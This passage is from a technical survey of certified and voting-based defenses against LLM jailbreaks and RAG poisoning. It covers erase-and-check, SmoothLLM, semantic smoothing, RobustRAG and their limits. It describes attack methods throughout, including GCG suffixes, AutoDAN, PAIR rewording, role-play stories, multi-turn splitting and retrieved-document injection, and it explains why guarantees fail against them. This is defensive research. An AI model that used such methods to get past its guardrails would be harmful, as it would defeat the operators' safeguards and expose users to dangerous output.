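A filter that is wrong on one text in a hundred would be respectable on its own, but if its mistakes were independent, erase-and-check with that filter would refuse almost a fifth of harmless prompts. The mistakes aren't independent, because neighboring texts differ by only one token, so the true refusal rate grows more slowly than the rate in the table.

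Kumar and colleagues measured much better results. With the Llama 2 filter and d = 20, erase-and-check passed 97% of 520 safe prompts, and with DistilBERT it passed 98% of 120. If the 21 checks were independent, a 97% pass rate would mean about 0.15% false alarms per check. The instruction to treat unclear or incomplete text as harmless presumably helped Llama 2. For DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues added shortened safe prompts, labeled as safe, to the training data.

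The choice of safe prompts also helped. Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write them, and typical ones ask about the life of Marie Curie or how solar energy works. They average 15 tokens, so a guardrail with d = 20 runs out of text on most of them before making 20 deletions. In insertion mode, DistilBERT's pass rate was 98.3% for 10, 20 and 30 deletions, and its running time hardly changed, as one would expect if there was little left to delete. A 500-token prompt requires 9,811 checks in insertion mode at d = 20, and these experiments don't show how many false alarms that would produce. With Llama 2, accuracy already fell faster for insertions than for suffixes, and Kumar and colleagues tested only up to 12 deletions.

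A better filter can't remove every false refusal, because deleting tokens can turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one. Deleting the end of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I build a bomb", which a filter should flag. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone asks how to make a bomb and then adds "Do not answer this". A reasonable person might call the full text benign.

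Any guardrail with this certificate has the same problem, even if it doesn't delete tokens. A certificate against every suffix of up to 20 tokens also covers the suffixes that make the request harmless, so the guardrail must refuse those prompts too. Chen and colleagues conclude that the certified suffix length shouldn't be too large. Being able to certify an 86% adversarial share is therefore partly a defect, because with 100 free tokens someone can turn almost any harmful opening into a legitimate question about it.

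### The Robustly Aligned LLM

A guardrail can try to remove adversarial tokens by deleting tokens at random instead of trying every deletion. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed a defense of this kind in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. It uses the target model itself as the voter instead of a separate filter.

The model first answers the unaltered prompt. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the defense makes n copies of the prompt, deletes a share p of the tokens at random from each, and has the model begin an answer to every copy. A copy counts as a refusal if its answer starts with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". If the share of refusals exceeds a threshold t, the defense refuses the prompt. Otherwise, it returns the original answer.

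The default settings are n = 20, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2. The share of refusals must exceed 20%, so the guardrail needs five refusals out of 20, although an appendix describes a shortcut that stops at four. The defense generates only the first ten tokens of each answer, so it adds just 12% to 19% to the running time of a normal answer.

Cao and colleagues chose a threshold above zero because deleting tokens from a harmless prompt can cause a false alarm, which is also why erase-and-check's false alarms add up. They give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can become "Do you apples?" A model might reply that it can't answer that, which would look like a refusal.

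### Two conditions, one of them much stricter

The theorem concerns a harmful request of N tokens into which an attacker inserts a block of M adversarial tokens at any position. It guarantees a refusal, given enough copies, if two conditions hold. The first is

N ≥ M(1 − p)/p.

Multiplying by p and adding pM to both sides gives p(N + M) ≥ M, or

M/(N + M) ≤ p.

The adversarial share can be at most p, because each copy loses p(N + M) tokens, and if that is fewer than M, no copy can lose all the adversarial tokens. With the default p, this condition seems to allow a prompt that is 30% adversarial.

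The second condition is much harder to meet. Cao and colleagues replace the adversarial tokens with neutral padding and ask how often the model refuses randomly shortened copies of the padded prompt. Wherever the padding is inserted, the refusal rate must exceed t + c, where c is the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the M inserted tokens. The proof subtracts c from this rate because the attacker might make the model allow every such copy it would have refused.

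A refusal rate can't exceed 1, so the condition can hold only if t + c is below 1. Put differently, the chance of losing all the adversarial tokens, 1 − c, must be greater than t. If each copy keeps K = (1 − p)(N + M) tokens, this chance is

1 − c = C(N, K) / C(N + M, K),

which is the chance of a clean vote for random subsets. For a prompt of 30 tokens and p = 0.3, each copy loses nine tokens. The chance of losing one particular token is 9/30. For two tokens it is (9/30) × (8/29), and for three it is that times 7/28.

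| Adversarial tokens out of 30 | Adversarial share | Chance that a copy loses them all | Can the theorem apply at t = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.30 | yes, if the model refuses over 90% of padded copies |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.083 | no |
| 3 | 10% | 0.021 | no |
| 9 | 30% | 0.00000007 | no |

All four rows satisfy the first condition, but only the first row can satisfy the second. A longer prompt doesn't help, because the chance of deleting one particular token is always p, and the chance of deleting two particular tokens is always below p², or 0.09. At the default settings, the theorem therefore certifies at most one adversarial token in a prompt of any length.

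The 90% in the first row is stricter than necessary, because the milder condition for attackers who only add tokens applies here. If a is the share of clean copies that the model refuses, 0.3a must exceed 0.2, so a must exceed two thirds. With a second token, even the milder condition fails, because 0.083a is always below 0.2.

Changing p can't solve the theorem's problem either. In the running example of a 20-token suffix on a 40-token request, a copy has more than a 20% chance of losing the whole suffix only if it keeps at most three of the 60 tokens. Erase-and-check needs only 21 votes to guarantee one clean vote in this example, because it deletes tokens from the end, where the suffix is.

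Chen and colleagues reach a similar limit for defenses that mask each token independently with probability β. If an attacker overwrites d tokens, the guaranteed refusal rate falls by 1 − βᵈ. They prove that this is the best possible bound based on the clean prompt's refusal rate alone. At the masking rates they consider typical, 25% or less, overwriting two tokens reduces the guaranteed rate to at most about 6%, so a defense with a refusal threshold of 10% or more can't be certified against more than one overwritten token.

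Chen and colleagues dealt with this by setting a refusal threshold of 0.0046%. They masked 10% of the tokens, had another model fill the gaps, and asked GPT-4o whether the result was harmful. With this threshold, they could certify the defense against an average of two overwritten tokens per AdvBench request. When they recalculated with a threshold of 10%, the certified number was zero. Such a low threshold is usable only if the detector almost never flags a masked version of a harmless prompt. They saw no false alarms on the harmless prompts they used to choose the threshold, but they point out that this doesn't establish the rate for harmless prompts in general.

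### Measured results far beyond the theorem

In experiments, the Robustly Aligned LLM stopped most attacks that its theorem doesn't cover. Cao and colleagues tested it on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives attack success rates without and with the defense.

| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 98.7% → 10.7% | 96.0% → 6.7% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 98.7% → 12.0% | 94.7% → 9.3% |
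| TAP | 98.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 12.7% |
| AutoDAN | 90.7% → 42.0% | 98.7% → 16.7% |

The defense slightly reduced how often the models answered harmless questions. Vicuna's rate fell from 99.3% to 98.7%, and Guanaco's fell from 95.3% to 92.0%.

Clean votes can't explain the defense's success against GCG. GCG's usual suffix has 20 tokens, which is 56% of the prompt when the request has 16. Deleting 30% of the 36 tokens removes about 11, so every copy keeps at least nine adversarial tokens and the theorem's first condition fails. As with SmoothLLM, the defense works because a damaged suffix usually stops working, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

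The hand-written jailbreaks are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. In one, about 280 words of role-play instructions precede a 13-word request, so over 95% of the words are adversarial. Randomly deleting 30% of such a prompt leaves most of the role-play in place, yet the defense stopped nearly nine in ten attacks of this type on Vicuna. Cao and colleagues' results don't show whether the models recognized the request again or merely responded to a garbled prompt with an apology, since either would count as a refusal.

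AutoDAN's 42% on Vicuna suggests that jailbreak prompts are not always fragile. AutoDAN also writes readable text, but its search selects for prompts that work, and many of them still worked on Vicuna after losing nearly a third of their tokens. Far fewer did on Guanaco.

Cao and colleagues also report that raising t to 0.35 on Vicuna eliminated all loss on harmless questions, while GCG's success rate rose modestly, from 10.7% to 15.3%. But at t = 0.35 the theorem certifies nothing, because the chance of losing even one adversarial token is only 0.3. The defense performed almost as well with no certificate as with a certificate for one token, so the theorem is a poor guide to choosing the settings.

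Without a useful certificate, the case for the defense rests on tests against attacks designed to defeat it. Cao and colleagues tried repeating the suffix so that some of it would survive the deletions. With two, three and five repetitions, the success rate against the defended model fell from 11% to 5%, 6% and 3%. But repetition also weakened the attack on the undefended model, where success fell from 100% to 46%, 34% and 31%. Of the attacks that still worked on the undefended model, 10% to 18% got past the defense, about the same as without repetition, so the test shows only that crude repetition is a bad attack.

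They also ran TAP and AutoDAN directly against the defended model, and neither found a working prompt. When they ran GCG with fresh random deletions at each step, its search made no progress. These results are encouraging but weaker evidence than they seem, because random deletions make it hard to measure whether a search is improving. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that broke nearly every non-random defense they tested, yet models behind randomized defenses still refused between 62% and 88% of the time. They attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of searching through randomness, and expect that many successful attacks exist that the search missed.

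## Do the guarantees apply when the attack is written in ordinary language?

The published guarantees mostly don't apply to attacks written in ordinary language. They cover attacks that add or replace a limited number of tokens, or that stop working when a few characters change. A jailbreak written as a story or a plausible excuse usually does neither. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues reported that with SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, the average success rate of such prompts was about the same as with no defense. In other tests the same defenses stopped many fluent attacks, but their theorems don't explain why.

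### Where the attack is

Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak semantic if it reads like normal text and contains no compact group of tokens whose removal would stop it from working. In one of their examples, the survivors of a plane crash have lost contact with society and need information to stay alive. The prompt introduces a programmer, a pharmacologist and a weapons maker who answer every question without moral scruples, and it sets the format of their answers. The story would still be clear if almost any one sentence were deleted.

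Some of these prompts, such as the role-play prompt from Cao and colleagues' tests, contain a separate request, but a guardrail would have to delete nearly the whole prompt to isolate it. For a 400-token prompt that ends in a 20-token request, erase-and-check in insertion mode would need about 80,000 checks. The version that deletes only from the end would never isolate the request, because it would delete the request first. Other attackers never state the request plainly. They ask how a character in a novel would carry out the task, or present the question as safety research, so no deletion leaves a text that the filter is known to recognize.

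SmoothLLM can work even when the attack can't be separated from the rest of the prompt, as long as the attack is fragile. If the whole prompt counts as the suffix, every changed character falls in it, and voting helps if the attack fails once about q% of its characters have changed. At q = 10%, about 41% of five-letter words contain a changed character, which ruins a string of symbols but often leaves a story readable. In tests by Kumarappan and Mehrotra, GCG was outlasted by PAIR, an ordinary-language attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another answers it. They attribute the difference to the fact that GCG depends on an exact string, while PAIR depends on the meaning of the prompt.

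The redundancy that made spam easy to certify helps the attacker here, because a role-play jailbreak repeats its premise and still works after a few words are changed.

Robust statistics assumes that most of the data are uncorrupted, but in a semantic jailbreak, one person chose every word with the same aim. If all those words count as adversarial, the adversarial share is 100% and every vote is based on adversarial text. A detector may still recognize the jailbreak, but the protection then comes from the detector's accuracy, and taking a median or majority of the votes adds no guarantee.

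### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which they ran on a workstation without a provider's moderation. They assembled 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, along with some of their own. The guard model Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a subset of its verdicts. The audit produced 13,800 records.

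Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defense assumes and what they would expect to see if semantic jailbreaks violate that assumption. With SmoothLLM, attacks should succeed at least as often as with no defense. With erase-and-check, the success rate should stay the same however many tokens the guardrail deletes, and all shortened versions of a prompt should get the same verdict.

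The audit also covered two voting defenses that have no jailbreak certificate. Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the tokens in each copy and has the model fill the gaps before the vote. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) introduced the method to get larger certificates for text classification. The filled-in words depend only on the visible ones, so if a copy hides every adversarial word, the attack doesn't affect its vote, and the model still votes on a complete sentence. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) tested the method on jailbreaks and reported measured success rates. Pratap and colleagues expected the method to fail on semantic attacks, because a model that sees 70% of a story can reconstruct the rest.

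The other defense, semantic smoothing, votes on reworded copies. The rewording was expected to preserve the harmful intent along with the rest of the meaning.

The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
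| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 |

None of the four defenses moved the average by more than 2.7 percentage points. For erase-and-check, the average was 13.16% whether the guardrail deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens, and the shortened versions of a prompt always got the same verdict. Both results match the predictions.

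The audit's erase-and-check figures don't match the published algorithm, though, which refuses a prompt if the filter flags even one shortened version. In 283 of the 1,800 records, every shortened version counted as unsafe, yet the audit lists 91 of these records as successful jailbreaks. Either the audit's implementation or its labels must differ from the original. If "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, a guardrail that followed the algorithm would have cut the average success rate to about 8%.

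The remaining 9,000 records concern two defenses that don't vote on copies. One is a filter for improbable text, whose perplexity test never flagged a prompt. The other monitors conversations in which the attacker splits a request over four turns, and it missed 88% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks. A model with a zero in the table can still be vulnerable to these conversations. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts without a defense, but attackers succeeded in 76% of its conversations.

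### How far to trust the numbers

Granite and Phi-4 determine the averages, because the other four models refused every prompt without a defense and so no defense could have helped them. On these two models together, attacks succeeded 40% of the time without a defense, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 31.5% with erase-and-check, 32% with self-denoised smoothing and 47% with semantic smoothing. With 200 undefended attempts, differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance. The audit therefore rules out a large benefit from SmoothLLM on these prompts, but not a small one.

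The fall from 56% to 28% on Granite under self-denoised smoothing is twice as large as the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4, which Pratap and colleagues describe as the largest effect in the single-prompt tests. The evidence for the fall is also much stronger (p < 0.001, compared with about 0.03 for the rise). The fall fits poorly with their prediction that the model would rebuild the attack. They suggest that hiding tokens sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help Granite.

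The rise on Phi-4 is one of 30 comparisons, and they didn't correct for making that many. The usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.0017. Their explanation is that misspellings disturb the wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse, so a model that only just refuses a prompt may start to answer it. If so, more misspellings should make Phi-4 even less safe, but they haven't tested this.

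Voting could explain part of the rise even if the misspellings had no effect. If Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to some prompt 75% of the time, a vote over ten copies returns a harmful answer 92% of the time. But when the average across prompts starts at 24%, voting alone can't raise it above about 30%, no matter how the harmful answers are distributed, so the remaining eight points must have another cause.

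That cause may be how the audit compared its runs. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. Yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11% with this defense, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce (p is about 0.0007). The runs with and without the defense probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the sampling settings or the judge's errors, and the same difference could have affected Phi-4.

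Some responses are also hard for an automated judge to classify. The plane-crash prompt ends with a request for only a brief confirmation that the model has understood, so the judge must determine whether agreeing to play along already counts as a jailbreak.

The prompts were non-adaptive, meaning that nobody wrote them to defeat a particular defense. An attacker who knew the defense could do at least as well, so the audit is lenient in this respect. The prompts had also circulated in public, and developers may have trained their models to refuse them, so the four perfect scores without a defense are weak evidence about how these models would handle a new story.

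### Fluent attacks that the defenses did stop

Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM helped considerably against PAIR, although their theorem does not cover PAIR prompts, because they have no suffix. They used ten copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy.

| Model | PAIR success without defense | With SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% |
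| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% |

The defense cut the average attack success rate from 53% to 21%, while a filter for improbable text cut it only to 36%. The defense helps, but how much varies widely between models. On Vicuna, attacks succeeded 57% as often with the defense as without it, so most altered copies of many of these prompts must still have worked, and adding more copies wouldn't stop those attacks.

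*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense designed with fluent attacks in mind. The model rewords each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing or reformatting. A small trained network chooses which kinds of rewording suit the prompt. The model then answers each reworded copy, and the defense follows the majority of the answers.

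Summarizing was the best single rewording against PAIR, because it can remove the context that makes a harmful request seem acceptable. One PAIR prompt describes a fictional world where crime is legal and untraceable, then asks how a character would commit mail fraud. The summary keeps the character and the fraud but drops the statement that crime is legal.

The next table gives success rates for attacks that Ji and colleagues ran directly against each defended model. AutoDAN, described earlier, is a search for readable jailbreaks. Each rate covers 50 harmful requests.

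| Attack and model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 76% | 48% | 28% | 34% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 20% |
| PAIR, Llama 2 | 16% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 90% | 56% | 60% | 42% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 | 36% | 28% | 24% | 18% |

Erase-and-check did better against PAIR, but it reduced the quality of answers for ordinary users much more. On one benchmark, GPT-4 preferred undefended Vicuna's answers to an older model's 87% of the time. The figure was 84% with semantic smoothing, 63% with erase-and-check and 59% with SmoothLLM. The network's training data included PAIR prompts, which may make the defense look stronger against PAIR than it is, but no AutoDAN prompts.

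Semantic smoothing has no certificate, and the theory of clean votes can't be used to derive one, because each reworded copy depends on the whole prompt and the attacker can therefore influence every vote. The defense works only when rewording happens to remove something the attack needs. This may be why its results are so much worse in the audit. A PAIR prompt may rely on one or two sentences that a summary drops, while the public prompts often repeat their premise at length. Pratap and colleagues add that rewording can help the attacker by expressing the request in a form the model hasn't learned to refuse.

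Ji and colleagues also found that gibberish suffixes may carry some meaning. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and 83 of the paraphrases used recognizable tactics, such as asking for the harmful answer as a poem or test code. When people saw one of Vicuna's answers and two paraphrased prompts, they correctly chose which prompt had produced the answer in 74% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 12%, so the attack seems to depend mostly on the exact string and only slightly on its readable meaning.

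### True theorems that don't apply

None of these jailbreaks refutes the theorem behind erase-and-check. With d = 20, a counterexample would be a request that the filter flags on its own but that the guardrail lets through when a 15-token suffix is added. The plane-crash story isn't a counterexample, because it isn't a flagged request with a short suffix added. The theorem covers the story only in the trivial case of zero added tokens, where it guarantees that the guardrail refuses the story if the filter flags it as written.

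Likewise, SmoothLLM's theorem does not cover a story that still jailbreaks the model after hundreds of character changes. By contrast, the certificate Cheng and colleagues published for Certified Semantic Smoothing is false even within its own setting, as the earlier example of a model with a trigger token showed.

The name of that defense is also misleading. Cheng and colleagues call the changeable part of the prompt "semantic", but their certificate covers only attacks that replace a limited number of tokens in that part. It doesn't cover insertions, and turning a 16-token request into a 400-token story takes at least 384 of them.

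A guardrail doesn't show which prompts its certificate covers, so a true theorem that doesn't apply can be as dangerous for an operator as a false one. Pratap and colleagues recommend that operators write down a defense's assumption and test it before deployment, including with at least one attack spread over several turns. They also advise reporting cases where the defense makes a model less safe.

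### What a certificate over meaning would have to bound

A certificate against semantic attacks would have to cover every prompt with the same harmful purpose, whatever its wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a related definition for guard models that check a language model's answers. A perfectly robust guard model gives the same label to an answer and all its meaning-preserving paraphrases. To test this, one language model generates paraphrases and a second labels which ones keep the meaning. The test is useful, but it can't include every paraphrase, and the second model's labels can be wrong. Jailbreaks also add new meaning, such as a persona or an excuse, so even a guarantee for all paraphrases of a plain request wouldn't cover them.

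Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid defining the set in words. A guardrail classifier first converts a text into a list of numbers x, its internal representation. The last step computes a score between 0 and 1,

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training and σ is an S-shaped function that always increases. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a cut-off τ. Since texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, they ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the results, with a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ in each dimension. The lowest weighted sum anywhere in the box is

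z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and very fast.

Every box failed for all three trained classifiers, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. A box can fail because of a low score at a corner where there is no text. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, the cut-off is 0.5, and two toxic texts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both texts have a weighted sum of 2 and a score of 0.88, so the classifier flags them. But the smallest box around them has a corner at (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12, so the box fails.

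Kezins and colleagues show that, besides the problem of empty corners, the classifier scored some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes as low as 0.002. A single such text makes the box around it fail, so running the classifier on the texts would have exposed the same weakness without a proof.

They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the representations and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier flags. At the cut-offs that best separated toxic from harmless texts, the share was 90% for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for the one on Llama 3.1 and 55% for the one on BERT. Lowering BERT's cut-off raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts instead of six. These shares are guarantees about typical toxic texts and may not cover the unusual ones an attacker looks for.

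Their proofs cover only the classifier's last step. A role-play story acts earlier, when the model converts the text into numbers, and can move a harmful request out of the region where the classifier flags it. Harmful texts can easily fall outside a certified region. The Llama box contained only 23% of toxic texts that hadn't been used to draw it, although the classifier itself flagged all 100 toxic texts in a separate test.

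To rule this out, a proof would have to bound how far any wording of a dangerous request can move its representation, and a voting guardrail would need such a bound for several detectors at once. If ten detectors all flag the plain request and the refusal threshold is six, the proof must show that no rewording evades more than four of them. According to Kezins and colleagues, even defining a workable neighborhood of texts with similar meaning is an open problem.

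## When does a prompt contain an honest majority?

A prompt contains an honest majority when independent sources supplied different parts of it and the attacker controls only a minority of the parts that answer the question. The usual case is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds the documents that best match the user's question, often five or ten, and adds them to the prompt. If the model answers from each of ten documents separately, a majority vote can still be correct when four of them are malicious. If all ten go into one prompt, one malicious document can determine the answer. The vote fails when an attacker gets many documents into the search results, and it loses accuracy on questions that no single document can answer.

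The attacker in this setting is a third party, such as the owner of a web page, and the user is the victim. Every voter reads the user's question, so a user who types a jailbreak can still influence all ten votes, as with any prompt written wholly by the attacker. The same arithmetic applies even though the votes here are answers instead of "refuse" or "allow".

### Ten documents in one prompt

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, gave language models ten documents with each question about current events and planted a prompt injection in one of them. With all ten documents in one prompt, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 64% to 12% when the malicious document came last and to 49% when it came first. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 64% when the malicious document came last and to 49% when it came first. On any question where such an attack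 works, the combined prompt has a breakdown point of 1/10, counted in documents, which is the same as that of the mean of ten readings.

Showing the same joined documents to several models doesn't fix this. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used models from three companies. When all the retrieved documents were malicious, the models' average agreement was 0.96 and they were wrong 99% of the time, but no vote could have helped because none of the documents were honest. When most of the documents were clean, attacks still succeeded on 13% of questions with one malicious document out of five and on 42% with two. A majority vote over five separate answers, one per document, withstands two malicious documents if the three clean ones all lead to the right answer.

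### How RobustRAG combines the answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defense of this kind with a certificate for generated text. The model answers the question from each document separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the document doesn't help, and the defense combines the answers without needing to identify which documents are malicious.

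For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a plain vote. Suppose an attacker gets k′ malicious documents into the k that the search returns. They push out the k′ lowest-ranked clean documents, which leaves k − k′ clean votes. The answer is certain to stay the same if, among those clean votes,

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′,

because the attacker can do no more than give k′ votes to the runner-up. If all the clean documents agree, ten documents survive four malicious ones, with six votes against four. Clean documents that disagree or don't help reduce this number. With one malicious document, five clean votes for the right answer, three for another and one "I don't know", the lead is two. That is enough against one malicious document but would not be enough against two.

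Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as votes for the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and has the model answer the question again from those keywords alone. Another version combines the answers while the model writes them. For each new token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns based on each document and picks the token with the highest total. One document can add at most 1 to any token's total, so k′ malicious documents can't overturn a lead greater than k′.

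At its default settings for short answers, the keyword version is weaker than a majority vote. If n documents produce an answer, it keeps any keyword that appears in at least 0.2n or three of the answers, whichever is less. With ten documents the threshold is at most two, so two malicious documents that agree can put any word on the keyword list. If only four clean documents produce an answer, the threshold drops to one, and one malicious document is enough. The printed certification procedure checks only words from the clean answers, so it misses these cases. An implementation should return no guarantee unless the threshold exceeds the number of malicious documents.

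The table gives accuracy for Mistral-7B with ten documents, using the keyword version for short answers. "Certified" is the share of questions that RobustRAG provably answers correctly no matter what one malicious document contains.

| Questions | No attack | Certified | Under tested attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | – |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% | 72% |
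| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 26% | 62–64% |

Without the RobustRAG defense, a prompt injection cut accuracy on the short RealtimeQA questions from 69% to 5%. RobustRAG lost almost no accuracy on them, but its certificate covers only about half of the questions it answered correctly under attack. Each figure is based on 100 questions.

Xiang and colleagues assume that useful clean documents outnumber malicious ones, which is stricter than requiring that most documents be clean. If only three of ten documents contain the answer and the other clean ones lead to "I don't know", three malicious documents can force a tie, so the vote tolerates at most two. Most of their tests used one malicious document, and certified accuracy was zero when five of the ten were malicious.

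RobustRAG can also put several documents in each group, which gives each voter more text but leaves fewer votes. Ten documents grouped in pairs give five votes, so the vote can tolerate two malicious documents in the worst case. Similarly, when a single prompt is split into disjoint blocks, longer blocks reduce the number of scattered adversarial tokens the vote can tolerate.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

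ReliabilityRAG, the defense from Shen and colleagues, uses the separate answers from each document only to select documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the defense finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads the whole selected set in one prompt, which loses less information than using keywords. The table gives accuracy on the same questions about current events.

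| Model and defense | No attack | Malicious document first | Malicious document last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, the largest consistent set is the set of clean documents as long as fewer than half are malicious. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result: when at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the chance of selecting any of them approaches zero as the number of documents grows. But the theorem requires the checker to wrongly flag as contradictory fewer than 1/(2m) of the pairs of clean answers, where m is the number of clean documents. That is 6.25% for eight clean documents and 1.25% for forty. Their checker is right about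 91% of the time on a standard benchmark. The benchmark tests a somewhat different task, but a checker with a 9% error rate would fail the condition even with eight clean documents.

For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly draws two documents at random and looks for a consistent majority among the resulting answers. Each document's chance of being drawn is 10% lower than that of the one ranked above it. Shen and colleagues report decent accuracy when 40% of 50 documents were malicious, but they placed the malicious documents at the bottom of the ranking. At their standard settings, the bottom 20 documents together have under 4% of the sampling weight, so about 7% of draws would include one. Malicious documents would appear in 57% of draws if they held the top four ranks, but in fewer than half if they held the bottom 38. The defense therefore depends on the search engine ranking malicious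 documents low. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a majority over small sets of documents instead of single documents. The defense turns every possible set of a given size into a vector and selects a set that lies close to more than half of the others. As with random subsets of tokens, more than half of the sets must be clean. Ten documents form 120 possible sets of three. One malicious document leaves 84 of these sets clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. In this example, a majority over sets therefore tolerates only one malicious document, while a majority over single documents can tolerate four.

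The main experiments used eight documents in sets of three, with a stated poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 documents. The condition holds with one malicious document (12.5%) but not with two (25%). On Natural Questions, the defense cut the attack success rate for the model Vicuna-7B from 45% to 1%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 53%. The certificate limits how far an attack can turn the selected vector, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The average limits under attack ranged from 48 to 134 degrees, while two vectors with nothing in common are only 90 degrees apart.

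*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and finds the geometric median of these changes, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The defense then gives the language model at most half of the documents, chosen because they are near that point and near each other. With one malicious document out of ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, compared with 24% to 65% when the documents were simply joined together. With two, the rate stayed below 14%. From about four malicious documents, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, so the defense failed slightly before the theoretical limit of five.

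The theorem behind RAGSentinel assumes that fewer than half of the documents are malicious and that they lie far from the clean ones. The defense subtracts the average of all k document vectors from each vector before it looks for the median, so the remainders add up to zero. The theorem requires the average of the clean remainders to be longer than k/(k − 2k′) times the largest distance between any two of them, where k′ is the number of malicious documents. With one malicious document out of ten, that document must be more than 12.5 times as far from the clean average as the two most distant clean documents are from each other. Clean documents by different authors probably seldom lie close enough together to meet this condition, so the case for RAGSentinel depends on its measured results.

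Mohanty and colleagues found that comparing documents with each other can fail well before half are malicious. One layer of their defense favors documents that share vocabulary with the rest, and they had derived that it would work until malicious documents were the majority. In tests, malicious documents began to outscore clean ones at 21% of the total for Natural Questions, 25% for HotpotQA and 56% for MS MARCO. They had expected an attacker's texts to resemble each other more than independently written texts do, but a formula based on this idea failed to predict the three figures. They conclude that operators have to measure the limit for each collection.

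### A majority of the documents retrieved

Whether a prompt contains an honest majority depends on the attacker's share of the documents that the search returns, which can be far larger than the attacker's share of the collection. Searches return text that resembles the question, and attackers can write such text. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker added five malicious texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts. These five were less than two millionths of the collection but made up, on average, 96% of the five texts that the search returned, and the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

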